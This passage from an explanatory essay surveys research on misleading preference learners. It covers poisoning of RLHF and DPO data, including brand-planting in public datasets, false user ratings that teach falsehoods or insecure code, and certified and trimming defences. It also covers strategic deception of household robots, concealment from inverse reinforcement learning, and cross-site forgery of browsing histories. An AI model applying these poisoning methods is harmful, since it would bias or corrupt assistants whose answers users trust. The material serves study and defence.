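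In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers then train the assistant to give answers that score well. A penalty, whose strength is again called $\beta$, keeps it close to a *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it was before this training. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the assistant's own probabilities to fit the comparisons. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, it minimises

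$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The score now measures how much training has raised the answer's probability. A false comparison therefore changes the assistant directly, and developers have no separate reward model to inspect.

### How many false comparisons an attacker needs

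In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) asked how few comparisons an attacker must add to make a system adopt a policy the attacker has chosen. They assumed that rewards are weighted sums of features, with weights $\omega$. They also assumed that the attacker knows the honest data and the training method, and can find two answers that differ by any chosen amount in each feature.

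To make RLHF arrive at target weights $\omega^\dagger$, the attacker can add

$$k = \left\lceil \frac{\big|\,\omega^{\dagger\top} \nabla \ell(\omega^\dagger)\,\big|}{\xi} \right\rceil, \qquad \xi = \max_x \frac{x}{1 + e^x} \approx 0.278$$

copies of a single comparison. Here $\ell$ is the training loss on the honest data, which includes a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large weights. The numerator measures how hard the honest data and the penalty pull the weights away from the target, and $\xi$ is the most that one false comparison can push back.

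A planted comparison has the most effect on training when a model with the target weights would prefer the planted answer about 78% of the time. If the preference is stronger, the model needs little correction, and if it is weaker, the two answers hardly differ. Developers could stop this exact form of the attack by deleting duplicates, but an attacker could probably get around that by rewording the answers.

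Honest comparisons unrelated to the target don't counteract it, so the attacker only has to overcome the penalty. Nika and colleagues derive bounds for honest data in general, which depend on the training method. The table gives these bounds for $n$ honest comparisons, ignoring rounding. Its second and third rows cover single answers rather than long sequences of actions.

| Training method | False comparisons needed |
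|---|---|
| RLHF without a reference policy | at most $\frac{2n+\lambda}{\xi}\left(\frac{\epsilon^2 SA}{s^2} + \lVert\bar\omega\rVert\frac{\epsilon\sqrt{SA}}{s}\right)$ |
| RLHF with a reference policy | at most $\frac{1}{\xi}\left(\lambda\lVert\omega^\dagger\rVert^2 + 2n\lVert\omega^\dagger\rVert\right)$ |
| DPO | at least $\frac{\lambda}{\xi}(d-t)^2 - n$ |

In the first row, $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\epsilon$ is the margin by which the target policy must outperform competing policies. $s$ measures how well the features separate the target from policies that differ in one action, and $\bar\omega$ stands for the weights the honest data alone would produce. In the last row, $d$ is the distance between the parameters of the target and reference policies, and $t$ is the error the attacker will accept.

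To illustrate the last two rows with invented numbers, suppose there are no honest comparisons, both methods use the same features, $\lambda = 1$, $\beta = 0.1$, $d = 10$ and $t$ is negligible. The reward weights then need a length of only $\beta d = 1$, because a weak penalty lets a small reward move the policy a long way. Four false comparisons are enough to control RLHF, while DPO takes 360. Much of this gap comes from using the same $\lambda$ for both methods, although it limits reward weights in RLHF and policy parameters in DPO.

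With 1,000 honest comparisons, the lower bound for DPO falls below zero, so it guarantees no protection, while the upper bound for RLHF rises to about 7,200. The bounds no longer show which method is easier to poison. Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO becomes harder to poison relative to RLHF as the target moves further from the reference policy. Their comparison is informative only if that distance is large or the honest dataset is small. They argue that attackers usually want a policy far from the reference, but a company that wants slightly warmer words about its drink may need only a small change. Whether the results carry over to large neural networks is also unclear, because the proofs cover only rewards and policies that depend linearly on features.

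### Planting a brand in public datasets

In an early experiment on language models, *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found that a small share of false comparisons could be enough to make a model mention a chosen company, group or organisation, such as Coca Cola or Pfizer, in a positive or negative way. The researchers poisoned two public datasets: Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), which infers preferences from votes on Reddit, and the part of HH-RLHF that covers helpfulness. Another language model wrote the planted answers, which closely resembled the answers people had originally preferred.

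Most of the false comparisons ranked a planted answer above one that people had rejected. The others taught the reward model to dislike mentions with the wrong sentiment. None of them ranked a planted answer above one that people had preferred, but the poisoned reward models usually did so anyway:

| Dataset | Comparisons added | Accuracy on honest pairs | Prefers the planted answer to the original favourite |
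|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 2,000 (4.6%) | 71.8% before, 71.8% after | 22.2% before, 87.8% after |
| SHP | 3,500 (1%) | 72.6% before, 72.7% after | 64.7% before, 89.8% after |

Developers who checked only accuracy on honest pairs would not notice the attack. The SHP model favoured the planted answers even before the attack, perhaps because a language model had written them and Reddit users had written the originals.

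The researchers then used each reward model to train a language model with 11 billion parameters. For every request, the language model wrote 32 answers, and the researchers trained it on the one the reward model scored highest. They repeated this three times and counted an attack as successful if the wanted mentions kept increasing and reached at least 10% of answers. By this standard, 18 of the 24 attacks succeeded. In ten of the twelve attempts to plant praise, the wanted mention appeared in at least 95% of answers. Criticism was harder to plant, and in five cases it appeared in at most 3% of answers.

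Users would soon notice a soft drink in almost every answer. Baumgärtner and colleagues didn't test a subtler attack that targets only certain requests. They also planted their answers in the examples that the language model imitated before the reward training, so the false comparisons alone didn't produce the result. They estimate that an attacker who can reach only the reward model's data would probably need a target that the assistant already mentions in more than about 5% of its answers.

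This suggests defending against the attack by getting the two kinds of training data from different sources. When the researchers used a clean reward model to choose among the poisoned language model's answers, it picked few that mentioned the target until most of the answers did.

### Ratings from ordinary users

Rating a model's answers may be easier for an attacker than planting comparisons in a public dataset, which takes some preparation. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who, like any ordinary user, can only send requests and rate the answers. The attacker can't write the answers, but can ask the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then give a thumbs-up when it chooses the false one. If developers later train on these ratings, the model may repeat the falsehood to everyone.

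The researchers simulated this with small open models, mostly using KTO, a training method that learns from single upvotes and downvotes. A model that had accepted invented facts about made-up creatures in 5% of multiple-choice questions accepted them in up to 65% after training on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them false. Acceptance of a false report about the financial markets rose from 34% to about 81%. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed.

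Adding honest ratings gave little protection. With 100 false ratings among 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false financial report 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the false ratings all push the model in the same direction, while most honest ratings concern other matters and can't cancel them out. This is consistent with Nika and colleagues' formula and with the walks past the lake, where one false recording outweighed 31 honest ones from a different trip.

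The attack may be weaker in conversation than on multiple-choice questions. When the researchers asked open-ended questions about the creatures or the markets, the model went back to its original answers, even when 2,000 of its 5,000 training ratings were false. In a preliminary test with 5,000 false ratings out of 10,000, it gave false answers 16% of the time. Insecure programming was easier to teach. It appeared in 60% of the model's solutions after only 200 false ratings, perhaps because the model already wrote insecure code sometimes and only had to do so more often.

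The researchers describe the DPO results as comparable, but the rates of 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones are much lower than the best KTO results. They didn't attack a commercial service, whose developers may filter ratings before using them.

At least one large company has trained a reward model on user feedback without major filtering. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model that learned from the "love" reactions users gave to answers from Meta's chatbot. The developers kept adversarial examples in the data to avoid introducing unexpected biases. Users gave this reaction to only about 0.1% of messages, so a million messages would yield about 1,000 reactions, and a campaign that added 100 more would supply about 9% of the total. Two other reward models, for helpfulness and safety, also guided the training and could have countered some of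 the damage from such a campaign.

Other developers have reduced the influence of ratings for reasons unrelated to attacks. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chat models in commercial use, found that users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common, but not to useful clarifying questions. *CharacterFlywheel* therefore did not train the model directly to earn good ratings, and used predicted ratings only as an extra score when ranking candidate answers. This should also limit the effect of false ratings from a third party, though the report didn't test that.

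Limiting how many ratings count from each account would make the attack harder. If only five counted per account, an attacker would need 40 accounts to supply 200. But the limit would also discard honest ratings from the assistant's most active users, who may know its faults best.

### Guarantees against an attacker who watches

Ratings arrive continuously, so an attacker can see how the assistant changes and adjust the next false rating. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) calculated limits, called *certificates*, on the average damage such an attacker can do over a long run, whatever strategy the attacker uses. In their model, each new piece of data is false with probability $\varepsilon$, and the attacker can give false data any value within a fixed range after seeing everything the learner has done so far.

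To derive it, the researchers choose a function $V$ of the model's weights $\theta$ and add its expected change in the next step to the current damage $\ell_{\text{adv}}$. For new weights $\theta'$ and a false data point $z$,

$$\text{average damage} \le \sup_{\theta,\, z}\Big(\ell_{\text{adv}}(\theta) + \mathbb{E}[V(\theta') \mid \theta, z] - V(\theta)\Big)$$

The changes in $V$ cancel out over a long run, so the average damage can't exceed the worst value of the whole bracket. A badly chosen $V$ gives a correct but uselessly high limit. Bose and colleagues use quadratic functions, and a computer can search efficiently among these for a good $V$.

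They applied this to HelpSteer, an open dataset in which answers have scores for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. It provides scores instead of comparisons, so this wasn't a Bradley-Terry model. An existing language model, BERT, turned each request and answer into a list of features, and the reward was a weighted sum of them. After each data point, the learner shrinks its weights slightly and, if its prediction wasn't confident enough, moves them towards the new data:

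$$\theta_{t+1} = (1 - \eta\rho)\,\theta_t + \eta z_t$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\rho$ sets how fast the effect of earlier training fades, and $z_t$ combines the features with the rating and has a length of at most 1.

Under this rule, the protection weakens as the attacker supplies more of the data, because false data can directly contribute at most $\varepsilon/\rho$, on average, to the length of the weights. At $\rho = 0.01$, a 1% corruption share could shift an answer's score by up to 1 point and a 5% share by up to 5, although the ratings run only from −1 to 1. Raising $\rho$ to 0.06 lowers the 5-point limit to 0.83, but the model also loses what it learned from honest data faster and fits that data less well.

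Bose and colleagues choose $\eta$ and $\rho$ to balance the error on honest data against the certificate. In the HelpSteer tests, poor settings weakened the certificate and left the model vulnerable to actual attacks. In separate tests on images, with 1% to 5% of the data false, the damage from the attacks they tried always stayed below the certified limit. Nobody knows how close a cleverer attacker could get to that limit. The method doesn't yet cover a reward model that is itself a deep network, as most reward models for chat assistants are.

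### Removing the most influential comparisons

A third party who can't add comparisons may still be able to reverse the labels on existing ones. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) points out that such an attacker has less freedom than one who writes new pairs, and that the effect of reversing a preference is harder to predict than the effect of changing a numerical reward.

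Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, propose a defence for DPO that doesn't try to find the false labels. If a policy depends on a weighted sum of features $\psi$, reversing a comparison always changes its pull on the training by the same amount,

$$s_i = \beta\,\lVert \psi(x_i, y_w) - \psi(x_i, y_l) \rVert$$

The developer can calculate this value from the two answers without knowing which label is right. Trim-K, the simpler version of the defence, removes the $K$ comparisons with the highest values, where $K$ is the largest number of labels the developer thinks an attacker could have reversed. Reversing labels doesn't change which comparisons Trim-K removes. Any reversed labels that remain can shift the average pull by at most $K s_{(K+1)}/(N-K)$, where $N$ is the size of the dataset and $s_{(K+1)}$ is the highest remaining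 value.

In what they describe as a severe stress test, the researchers reversed 30% of the labels in a set of 160,000 comparisons from SHP. They measured how far the resulting policy was from one trained on clean data, with zero meaning no difference. When the attack targeted the most influential comparisons, the distance was 0.155 for ordinary DPO, 0.018 for Trim-K, which removes these comparisons, and 0.064 for a gentler version that gives them less weight.

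This attack is the ideal case for Trim-K, because if the attacker reverses exactly the comparisons that the defence removes, only honest ones are left. The remaining 0.018 comes from discarding the most informative 30% of the data. Trimming helped much less when the attacker chose labels to steer the model towards a particular policy. Adding trimming to a penalty for moving away from the reference policy reduced the distance from 0.130 to 0.118.

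Honest users are worse off under this defence even if nobody attacks, because the assistant can often learn most from answers that differ a lot. Yang and colleagues found that with smaller attacks, the loss of good data and the effect of the penalty could do more harm than the false labels would have done. The developer also has to guess $K$. If the guess is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the defence discards more honest judgements than necessary.

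## Parties that mislead by their own costly conduct

Giving an assistant a false rating takes one click, but misleading it by one's own conduct is usually more burdensome because people have to live with what they do. Suppose a household robot watches some housemates cook for a month and then takes over the cooking. One of them wants the robot to use more chilli. He can push it that way by making and eating dinners that are far hotter than he likes.

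The robot is right that he cooked those dinners. Its only mistake is about how much chilli he likes, and this leaves the other housemates worse off.

### Several principals, one robot

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies situations like this one. In an *assistance game*, a robot works for a person whose reward function it doesn't know at first. If it has only one principal, she gains by showing it clearly what she wants. In a *multi-principal assistance game*, the robot tries to maximise the sum of several people's rewards, while each person cares only about their own. Any of them may then gain by giving the robot a false impression.

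Such a robot in effect holds an election in which people vote by their conduct. Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that every voting rule that doesn't use chance allows only two outcomes, lets one voter decide, or sometimes rewards people for voting against their real preferences. In 1978 he showed that adding chance does very little to solve these problems.

Suppose three housemates vote on dinner, and the robot breaks ties at random. One of them values pasta at 0.5, curry at 0.4 and soup at 0.1. If one of the others votes for curry and the other for soup, her vote for pasta produces a three-way tie, which is worth 1/3 to her on average. Voting for curry gets her 0.4, so she does that instead.

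A robot that averages demonstrations rewards exaggeration in the same way. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms*, worked out the best exaggeration against a learner that matches average features. Suppose that $f^*$ is the average that would make the robot behave as person $i$ wants, and that the $N - 1$ others demonstrate features $f_j$. Person $i$ should then demonstrate something as close as possible to

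$$f_i = N f^* - \sum_{j \ne i} f_j$$

Suppose a robot averages the amounts of chilli that the two people in a household cook with. If one person uses 1 spoonful and the other wants the robot to use 3, the second person should cook with 5, because the average of 1 and 5 is 3. A computer can quickly find the best false demonstration even for tasks with many steps, so the difficulty of the calculation doesn't prevent this kind of deception.

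Whether a person gains by exaggerating depends on what the other demonstrators value. In the earlier paper's small gridworld with three features, one person had the reward weights (0.9, 1, 0). That person did best by demonstrating honestly when the other person cared only about the first feature, but did better with a false demonstration when the other person cared only about the third, which the first person didn't value.

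### What people reveal by acting for themselves

Gibbard's theorem applies when voting itself costs nothing. To study votes that do have a cost, the earlier paper used a *multi-armed bandit*, a standard problem named after slot machines, in which a player repeatedly chooses one of several arms to pull. The arms might be dishes, where each person knows how much they value each dish and each person's values add up to 1. The robot sees which dish a person chooses but not how much they enjoy it. After each person has had $T$ turns, the robot makes one choice for everybody.

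Let $R^*$ be the value of a person's favourite dish, $\Delta$ the gap between the favourite and the next best, and $s$ a share between 0 and 1. If

$$T > \frac{R^*}{(1-s)\,\Delta}$$

then choosing the favourite in fewer than a share $s$ of the turns is always worse than choosing it every time. Someone who does so loses more than $(1-s)T\Delta$ on their own dinners, while the robot's single dinner can't be worth more than $R^*$ to them.

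The housemate who likes pasta has $R^* = 0.5$ and $\Delta = 0.1$, so with $s = 1/2$ the condition is met after more than ten turns. Suppose the robot counts the dish she chooses most often as her vote. Cooking something else now and then wouldn't change her vote. If she cooked something else most of the time, she would lose more than the robot's dinner is worth to her, so her best plan is to cook pasta every time.

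The later paper extends this to any rule the robot might use. It assumes that person $i$ picks their conduct $\tau_i$ to maximise

$$b\, R_i(\tau_i) + \mathbb{E}\big[R_i(\tau_{\text{robot}})\big]$$

where $b$ is the weight they put on the direct results of their own actions. If rewards are whole numbers from 0 to $M$, then $b > M$ is enough to make honest conduct the best policy whatever the others do. A dishonest act costs at least $b$, while the robot's action can't be worth more than $M$. If rewards can take any value and the smallest gap below the best one is $\delta$, the condition becomes $b > M/\delta$. Fickinger and colleagues call a game *collegial* when people earn enough of their reward through their own work to meet such a condition.

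This result requires that people know their own rewards, that there are finitely many possible actions, and that people value the same things in their own work as in the robot's. The paper gives no proof and defines $M$ as the largest reward for a single step. The argument is clear for a task with one step, but over a longer task the robot's actions could be worth many times $M$ in total, so a cautious designer would use the largest possible total instead of $M$. The condition is also very hard to meet when someone has almost no preference between options, because $\delta$ is tiny.

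Even a weight too small to rule out lying reduces it. Fickinger and colleagues considered three voters, three options and every possible set of values that add up to 1. With $b = 0$, a third of these sets sometimes give a voter reason to vote dishonestly. With $b = 1$, only a ninth do. For example, the housemate who likes pasta gained 0.4 − 1/3, or about 0.07, by voting for curry, but she loses 0.1 if she also has to eat what she votes for. The earlier paper gave the difference between the two shares as one ninth, but the geometry supports the later figures.

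A robot that knows only everyone's favourite can still choose badly. Suppose one person values three dishes at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The second dish is worth the most in total, but neither person would cook it. Fickinger and colleagues propose a procedure in which the robot grants each person a given option only once, so that people work down their lists and reveal a full ranking.

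Fickinger and colleagues illustrate the danger of votes without consequences with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that learned from its conversations. In less than a day, pranksters trained it to make racist comments. They argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such comments have consequences for whoever writes them. Nobody tested this, but anonymous users clearly had little to lose.

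### The break-even point

Whether deception pays also depends on how long the robot will act on what it has learned. Suppose a false act costs the deceiver 0.2 a round and he has to keep it up for $m$ rounds. The robot then favours him for $n$ rounds, each worth 0.3 more to him than a round with a robot he hadn't misled. Deception pays when

$$0.3\,n > 0.2\,m, \qquad \text{that is, when } n > \tfrac{2}{3}\,m$$

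After 30 evenings of overheated dinners, he comes out ahead if the robot cooks for more than 20 evenings. If he has only an even chance of swaying the robot, it has to cook for more than 40.

Household robots will probably act for much longer than they watch. If the robot cooks for 1,000 evenings after watching for 30, he could lose up to 10 points on each false dinner, fifty times the loss assumed here, before the plan left him worse off. The number of false acts needed also matters more than the length of the observation. If three odd dinners out of thirty are enough to sway the robot, $m$ is 3, and his gains exceed his losses by the robot's third evening of cooking.

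A robot could limit his gains by going back to watching every so often. With these numbers, it would have to watch at least three evenings for every two it cooks, so it would lose much of its value as a cook.

### Choosing slightly worse to hide a preference

The housemate wants the robot to believe something false. Someone who only wants to keep an observer from learning the truth may have to give up less. *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022) studies a decision-maker who knows that an adversary is using IRL on its choices and deliberately makes slightly worse ones to spoil the inference.

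The adversary relies on a test that the economist Sydney Afriat published in 1967. It checks whether someone's choices fit any *utility function*, which is the economists' term for a reward function. Suppose a shopper spends her whole budget every day. Let $p_t$ be the list of prices on day $t$ and $x_t$ the quantities she buys. Her purchases fit some utility function that always rises with quantity exactly when there are numbers $u_t$ and $\lambda_t > 0$ such that, for every pair of days $s$ and $t$,

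$$u_s - u_t \le \lambda_t\, p_t \cdot (x_s - x_t)$$

Here $u_t$ is how good day $t$'s basket is, and $\lambda_t$ is the value to her of extra money that day. If day $s$'s basket would have cost no more at day $t$'s prices than the one she bought, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so day $s$'s basket can't be better.

She fails the test if her choices form a cycle. Suppose tea costs 1 and coffee 2, and she buys one tea and four coffees. The next day the prices are reversed, and she buys four teas and one coffee. Each day she pays 9 for one basket when she could have had the other for 6, so she would have to prefer each basket to the other.

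Unlike the Boltzmann model, the basic test makes no allowance for mistakes. If the shopper passes, the test yields a set of utility functions that explain her choices equally well. Analysts often want a single function and may take it from the centre of the set (Krishnamurthy, 2025, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*). The shopper can therefore hide her true utility function by making choices that leave it near the edge.

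An example with invented numbers shows how little the shopper can lose by doing this. She has 12 to spend each day, and her satisfaction depends on the number of teas multiplied by the number of coffees. Tea costs 1 and coffee 2 on the first day, and the prices are reversed on the second.

| First day's basket | Second day's basket | Teas × coffees | Extra cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|
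| 6 teas, 3 coffees | 3 teas, 6 coffees | 18 | 3 |
| 5 teas, 3.5 coffees | 3.5 teas, 5 coffees | 17.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 teas, 4 coffees | 4 teas, 4 coffees | 16 | 0 |

The two baskets in each row are equally good to her, so the left-hand side of Afriat's inequality is zero. The last column therefore gives the margin by which her true utility passes the test, apart from the factor $\lambda_t$. She can halve this margin by giving up less than 3% of the product, and remove it by giving up 11%. Near the best choice, her loss grows with the square of her distance from it, so small departures lose her little. If she buys the same basket whatever the prices, the observer can't tell how readily she would swap tea for coffee.

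### A radar that hides what it is optimising

In Pattanayak and colleagues' main example, a *cognitive radar*, which adapts its signals to whatever it is tracking, takes the place of the shopper. The observer is a hostile target that manoeuvres in different ways and records how the radar responds. If the target can infer what the radar is optimising, it can jam the radar more effectively. The target's manoeuvres correspond to prices, and the radar's precision in each mode corresponds to purchases.

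The radar's designers choose how much to conceal by setting a number $\eta$ between 0 and 1. In Krishnamurthy's version, the radar looks for altered responses $\tilde{x}_k$ that stay within its budget and lose as little utility $U$ as possible:

$$\min_{\tilde{x}} \sum_k \big[U(x_k) - U(\tilde{x}_k)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{margin}(\tilde{x}) \le (1-\eta)\,\text{margin}(x)$$

At $\eta = 0$ nothing changes, and at $\eta = 1$ the true utility only just passes Afriat's test. The problem may have several local optima, so a computer is not guaranteed to find the best solution overall.

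Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2021), in *How can a Cognitive Radar Mask its Cognition?*, simulated 50 manoeuvres against a radar with two modes. As expected, the radar had to depart further from its best responses to conceal more, but how far depended heavily on its utility. For the same margin, a radar that maximised the sum of the squares of its two precisions had to depart only about a tenth as far as one that maximised their plain sum.

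In the 100-round 2022 simulation, the radar hid its spending limit, rather than its utility, by deliberately breaking that limit. As the researchers raised $\eta$ from 0.05 to 0.95, the radar had to break the limit by more, though they describe the breaches as small compared with the damage to the adversary's inference. That comparison is hard to judge because the simulations measure the radar's sacrifice by changes in its responses or limit, not by how many targets it loses.

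An adversary with noisy measurements needs a statistical version of the test. In *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?*, Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022) have the radar maximise the chance that the adversary wrongly concludes from this test that the radar isn't optimising anything, while keeping the radar's lost performance within a set limit. They again report that small deviations cause a lot of confusion.

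All of this work assumes that the adversary doesn't suspect concealment and that the radar knows which method the adversary is using. Pattanayak and colleagues leave suspicious adversaries to future research. Such an adversary could send more probes, and the radar would have to give up some performance on each one.

Hiding a preference from a household robot is also less dangerous than convincing it of a false one, because a robot that knows it can't tell what someone wants can ask. The housemate's chilli makes the robot confident in a false belief, so it sees no need to ask.

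### When someone else bears the cost

In both models, the observer watches the deceiver. The housemate and the radar do worse when they deceive because the conduct that serves as evidence also determines how well they do. The deceptive suspects in the crumb experiment were also worse off, because they took a longer way back.

An outsider doesn't have this problem. The neighbour spent a few minutes putting two apples in Alice's basket and then went on living as he liked. In Fickinger and colleagues' formula, his $b$ is close to zero because the false evidence affects his reward only through the robot. If placing the apples reduces his reward by 0.2 once and each day of harvesting is worth 0.3 to him, he comes out ahead after a single day. Someone who misleads thousands of assistants with one web link spends almost no effort on each.

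The extra effort may even fall on the victim. When someone secretly blocks the direct path to the shop, the owner walks four extra steps every day, and the robot takes her effort as proof that she loves the lake. A robot that trusted evidence more because it took effort to produce would be especially easy to fool this way. Conduct that takes extra effort is good evidence of a preference only if the person freely chose it over an easier option. The housemate who chose mealtimes by tossing a coin is an intermediate case, since he also had to eat at odd hours.

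The comparison of losses and gains does apply to outsiders. A robot can make evidence harder to stage by requiring it from several separate days. If the robot waits for ten days of evidence, the neighbour has to enter the garden ten times. He loses 0.2 on each visit, so he needs seven days of harvesting to profit. Alice also gets ten chances to catch him, which may deter him more than the effort. But the ten-day requirement also makes an honest Alice wait ten days before the robot starts to help.

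### Giving manipulable evidence less weight

Another way to discourage deception is to reduce what the deceiver gains from it. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows that a decision-maker can become more accurate by relying on manipulable data less than seems justified. One of the paper's examples is a sales platform that ranks products by their ratings, which unscrupulous sellers can raise by paying for fake reviews.

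In their model, each person or product has a true value $h$ that the decision-maker wants to estimate. The decision-maker sees only a signal

$$x = h + k\,w\,g$$

where $g$ is how able or willing the person is to manipulate the signal, $k$ is how easy the signal is to manipulate, and $w$ is the weight the decision-maker gives it. People see the rule before they act, and manipulate more when the signal counts for more. The estimate is $w x$ plus a constant that corrects for average manipulation. If $h$ and $g$ are unrelated and each has a variance of 1, the average squared error is

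$$(1-w)^2 + k^2 w^4$$

The first term is the error from giving too little weight to real differences. The second is the error from manipulation, which grows quickly because a higher weight both encourages manipulation and increases its effect on the estimate.

The table compares four policies for $k = 1$. The weights are Frankel and Kartik's, and the errors follow from the formula.

| Policy | Weight | Average squared error |
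|---|---|---|
| Ignore the signal | 0 | 1.00 |
| Assume nobody manipulates it | 1 | 1.00 |
| Re-estimate the weight until it stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commit to the best weight | 0.59 | 0.29 |

At a weight of 0.68, the decision-maker is making the best use of the data people produce under that rule. Lowering the weight slightly does very little harm, for the same reason that the shopper lost little when she first moved away from her best basket. But the change immediately reduces manipulation, which makes the data more informative.

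The decision-maker has to keep the weight at the lower value, 0.59. People manipulate less in response to that weight, and the data they then produce would justify a weight of 0.74. But if the decision-maker raises the weight and people find out, they will go back to manipulating more.

Lowering the weight on a signal helps only under certain conditions. If everyone manipulates equally, the decision-maker can subtract the same amount from every signal and lose no information. If a deceiver doesn't know the rule, or would act the same whatever the weight, lowering the weight below the one that gives the best estimate doesn't deter them. Sometimes the best weight is higher than 1. If sellers of poor goods are the most eager to manipulate their ratings but can only raise them a little, their fake reviews narrow the gap with good sellers, and the platform has to amplify the remaining differences.

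In the model, careful weighting helps little when evidence is very easy to fake. As $k$ grows, the best weight falls towards zero. At $k = 10$ it is about 0.16, and even with that weight the average squared error is 0.77, not much better than ignoring the signal. So when an outsider can stage a scene or plant a record with very little effort, the robot can't rely on careful weighting alone and would do better to look for evidence that is harder to fake.

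The lower weight also hurts honest people. If nobody manipulates anything, a weight of 0.59 produces an average squared error of 0.17, whereas full trust would produce none. The cooking robot would then make meals closer to average than the housemates want.

In return, exaggerating becomes less attractive. If the robot adjusts its cooking in proportion to the weight it gives the evidence, a weight of 0.59 reduces the housemate's gain from 0.3 to about 0.18 a round, and the robot has to cook for more than $1.1m$ rounds, instead of $\tfrac{2}{3}m$, before his plan leaves him better off. When the robot faces a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to keep the pans on the counter, a lower weight helps only if it is enough to change the robot's decision.

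## Web pages that write false histories and memories for personalised services

Alice's neighbour had to enter her garden to mislead her robot, but the owner of a web page can remotely mislead a service about what thousands of visitors want, because each visitor's browser sends the service the false evidence. Researchers demonstrated this in 2013 on sites that recommend videos, search results and products. By early 2026, companies were trying to manipulate the memories of AI assistants in a similar way.

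### False entries in a browsing history

Personalised services record what each person watches, searches for or looks at, and use that history to decide what to show next. A web page can add false entries to this history through *cross-site request forgery*. Without the visitor noticing, hidden code on the page makes their browser send a request to another service, such as a search they never typed. The browser attaches the cookie that identifies the visitor, as it would for a real search, so the service adds the false search to that person's history.

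Xing, Meng and colleagues (2013), in *Take This Personally*, tested this on YouTube, Google Search and Amazon. They first had to work out how each service used the history, because the most effective false entry wasn't always the item they wanted to promote. YouTube recommended videos that people with similar histories had enjoyed, but not videos the user had already watched. To promote a video, the researchers therefore added false views of other videos that its viewers tended to watch.

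The researchers tested this on new accounts by promoting 100 popular channels in turn and checking what YouTube suggested beside 114 other videos. The promoted channel filled both of the places for personal recommendations every time. The researchers also succeeded in promoting a video of their own, after volunteers had watched it together with another of their videos fewer than 70 times.

The attack was less effective on established accounts. Of 22 volunteers with long histories, 14 saw a promoted video beside each of the three videos they watched after the attack. Ten volunteers shared their histories, and those who had watched more tended to be less affected, probably because the false views made up a smaller share of their histories. But the promoted videos still appeared almost 80% of the time for one account with almost 3,500 earlier views.

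Google Search used both a person's last few searches and their whole history, and the researchers attacked each separately. They counted an attack on a first-page result as successful if the result moved up at all, and an attack on a lower result only if that result reached the first page.

| Original position | False entries aimed at | Pages tried | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First page, below the top | Recent searches | 846 | 44% |
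| First page, below the top | Whole history | 4,959 | 17% |
| Second or third page | Recent searches | 1,290 | 28% |
| Second or third page | Whole history | 11,020 | under 1% |

Attacks on recent searches worked more often, but they wore off after ten minutes or four further searches, whichever came first. Attacks on the whole history lasted much longer. Of 100 pages they had moved up, 72% kept their gains after 60 unrelated searches. The success rates for these longer-lasting attacks are somewhat generous, because the researchers tried up to 25 sets of search terms for each page and needed only one to work. A real attacker could run the same trials on a private account and use the best set on visitors.

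Amazon stored each customer's latest views and searches in the browser, so one false search was enough to replace the last real one. The researchers tried to promote 3,200 bestsellers, and about 78% of them appeared on the home page of a new account. The rate for gift cards was only 5%, because Amazon tended to show its own cards instead.

A service can block forged requests by accepting only those that carry a token from its own pages. Xing and colleagues point out that it would then lose what it learns from people's genuine activity on other sites, such as searches typed into a Google box on someone else's page. Browser makers have since limited when a request from one site can carry a visitor's login to another, so the simplest of these attacks would probably fail in many cases today. The success rates apply to the services as they were in 2013.

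### Making a visitor look valuable

A dishonest website owner can also make money directly from false histories, by making visitors look interested in something expensive. Advertisers pay more to reach people who seem interested in certain products, and the website that shows the advertisement gets a share. In *Your Online Interests*, Meng, Xing and colleagues (2014) tested this on DoubleClick, Google's advertising exchange, with a page that secretly loaded other sites in the visitor's browser. To avoid attacking real people, they replayed a week of browsing that 619 people had agreed to share.

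The effect depended on how much evidence an advertiser required. Some advertisers target anyone who has visited their site. After one hidden visit to such a site, that advertiser's share of the advertisements on the researchers' test page rose from about 2% to 56%. After hidden visits to five advertisers' sites, their combined share was 88%. Others target people by broad interests that the exchange infers from their browsing. Hidden visits to health sites raised the share of health advertisements only from 23% to 31%, and the largest increase in any category was 12 percentage points.

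The researchers estimated that using both methods would raise advertising income on 19 real websites by an average of 34%, compared with only 2% for false broad interests alone. They calculated these figures from a published index of advertising prices, so the figures don't measure what a dishonest owner would actually have received. The estimates ranged from a slight loss on one site to more than double the income on another.

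The advertisers bear most of the cost, since they pay extra to advertise to people who don't want their products. They could protect themselves by targeting only visitors who had put something in a shopping basket, but they would then reach fewer people. The exchange could also wait for an interest to show up across many visits before acting on it, but it would then respond more slowly to genuine interests, like the robot that waits for ten days of evidence before picking Alice's apples.

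### Links that ask an assistant to remember

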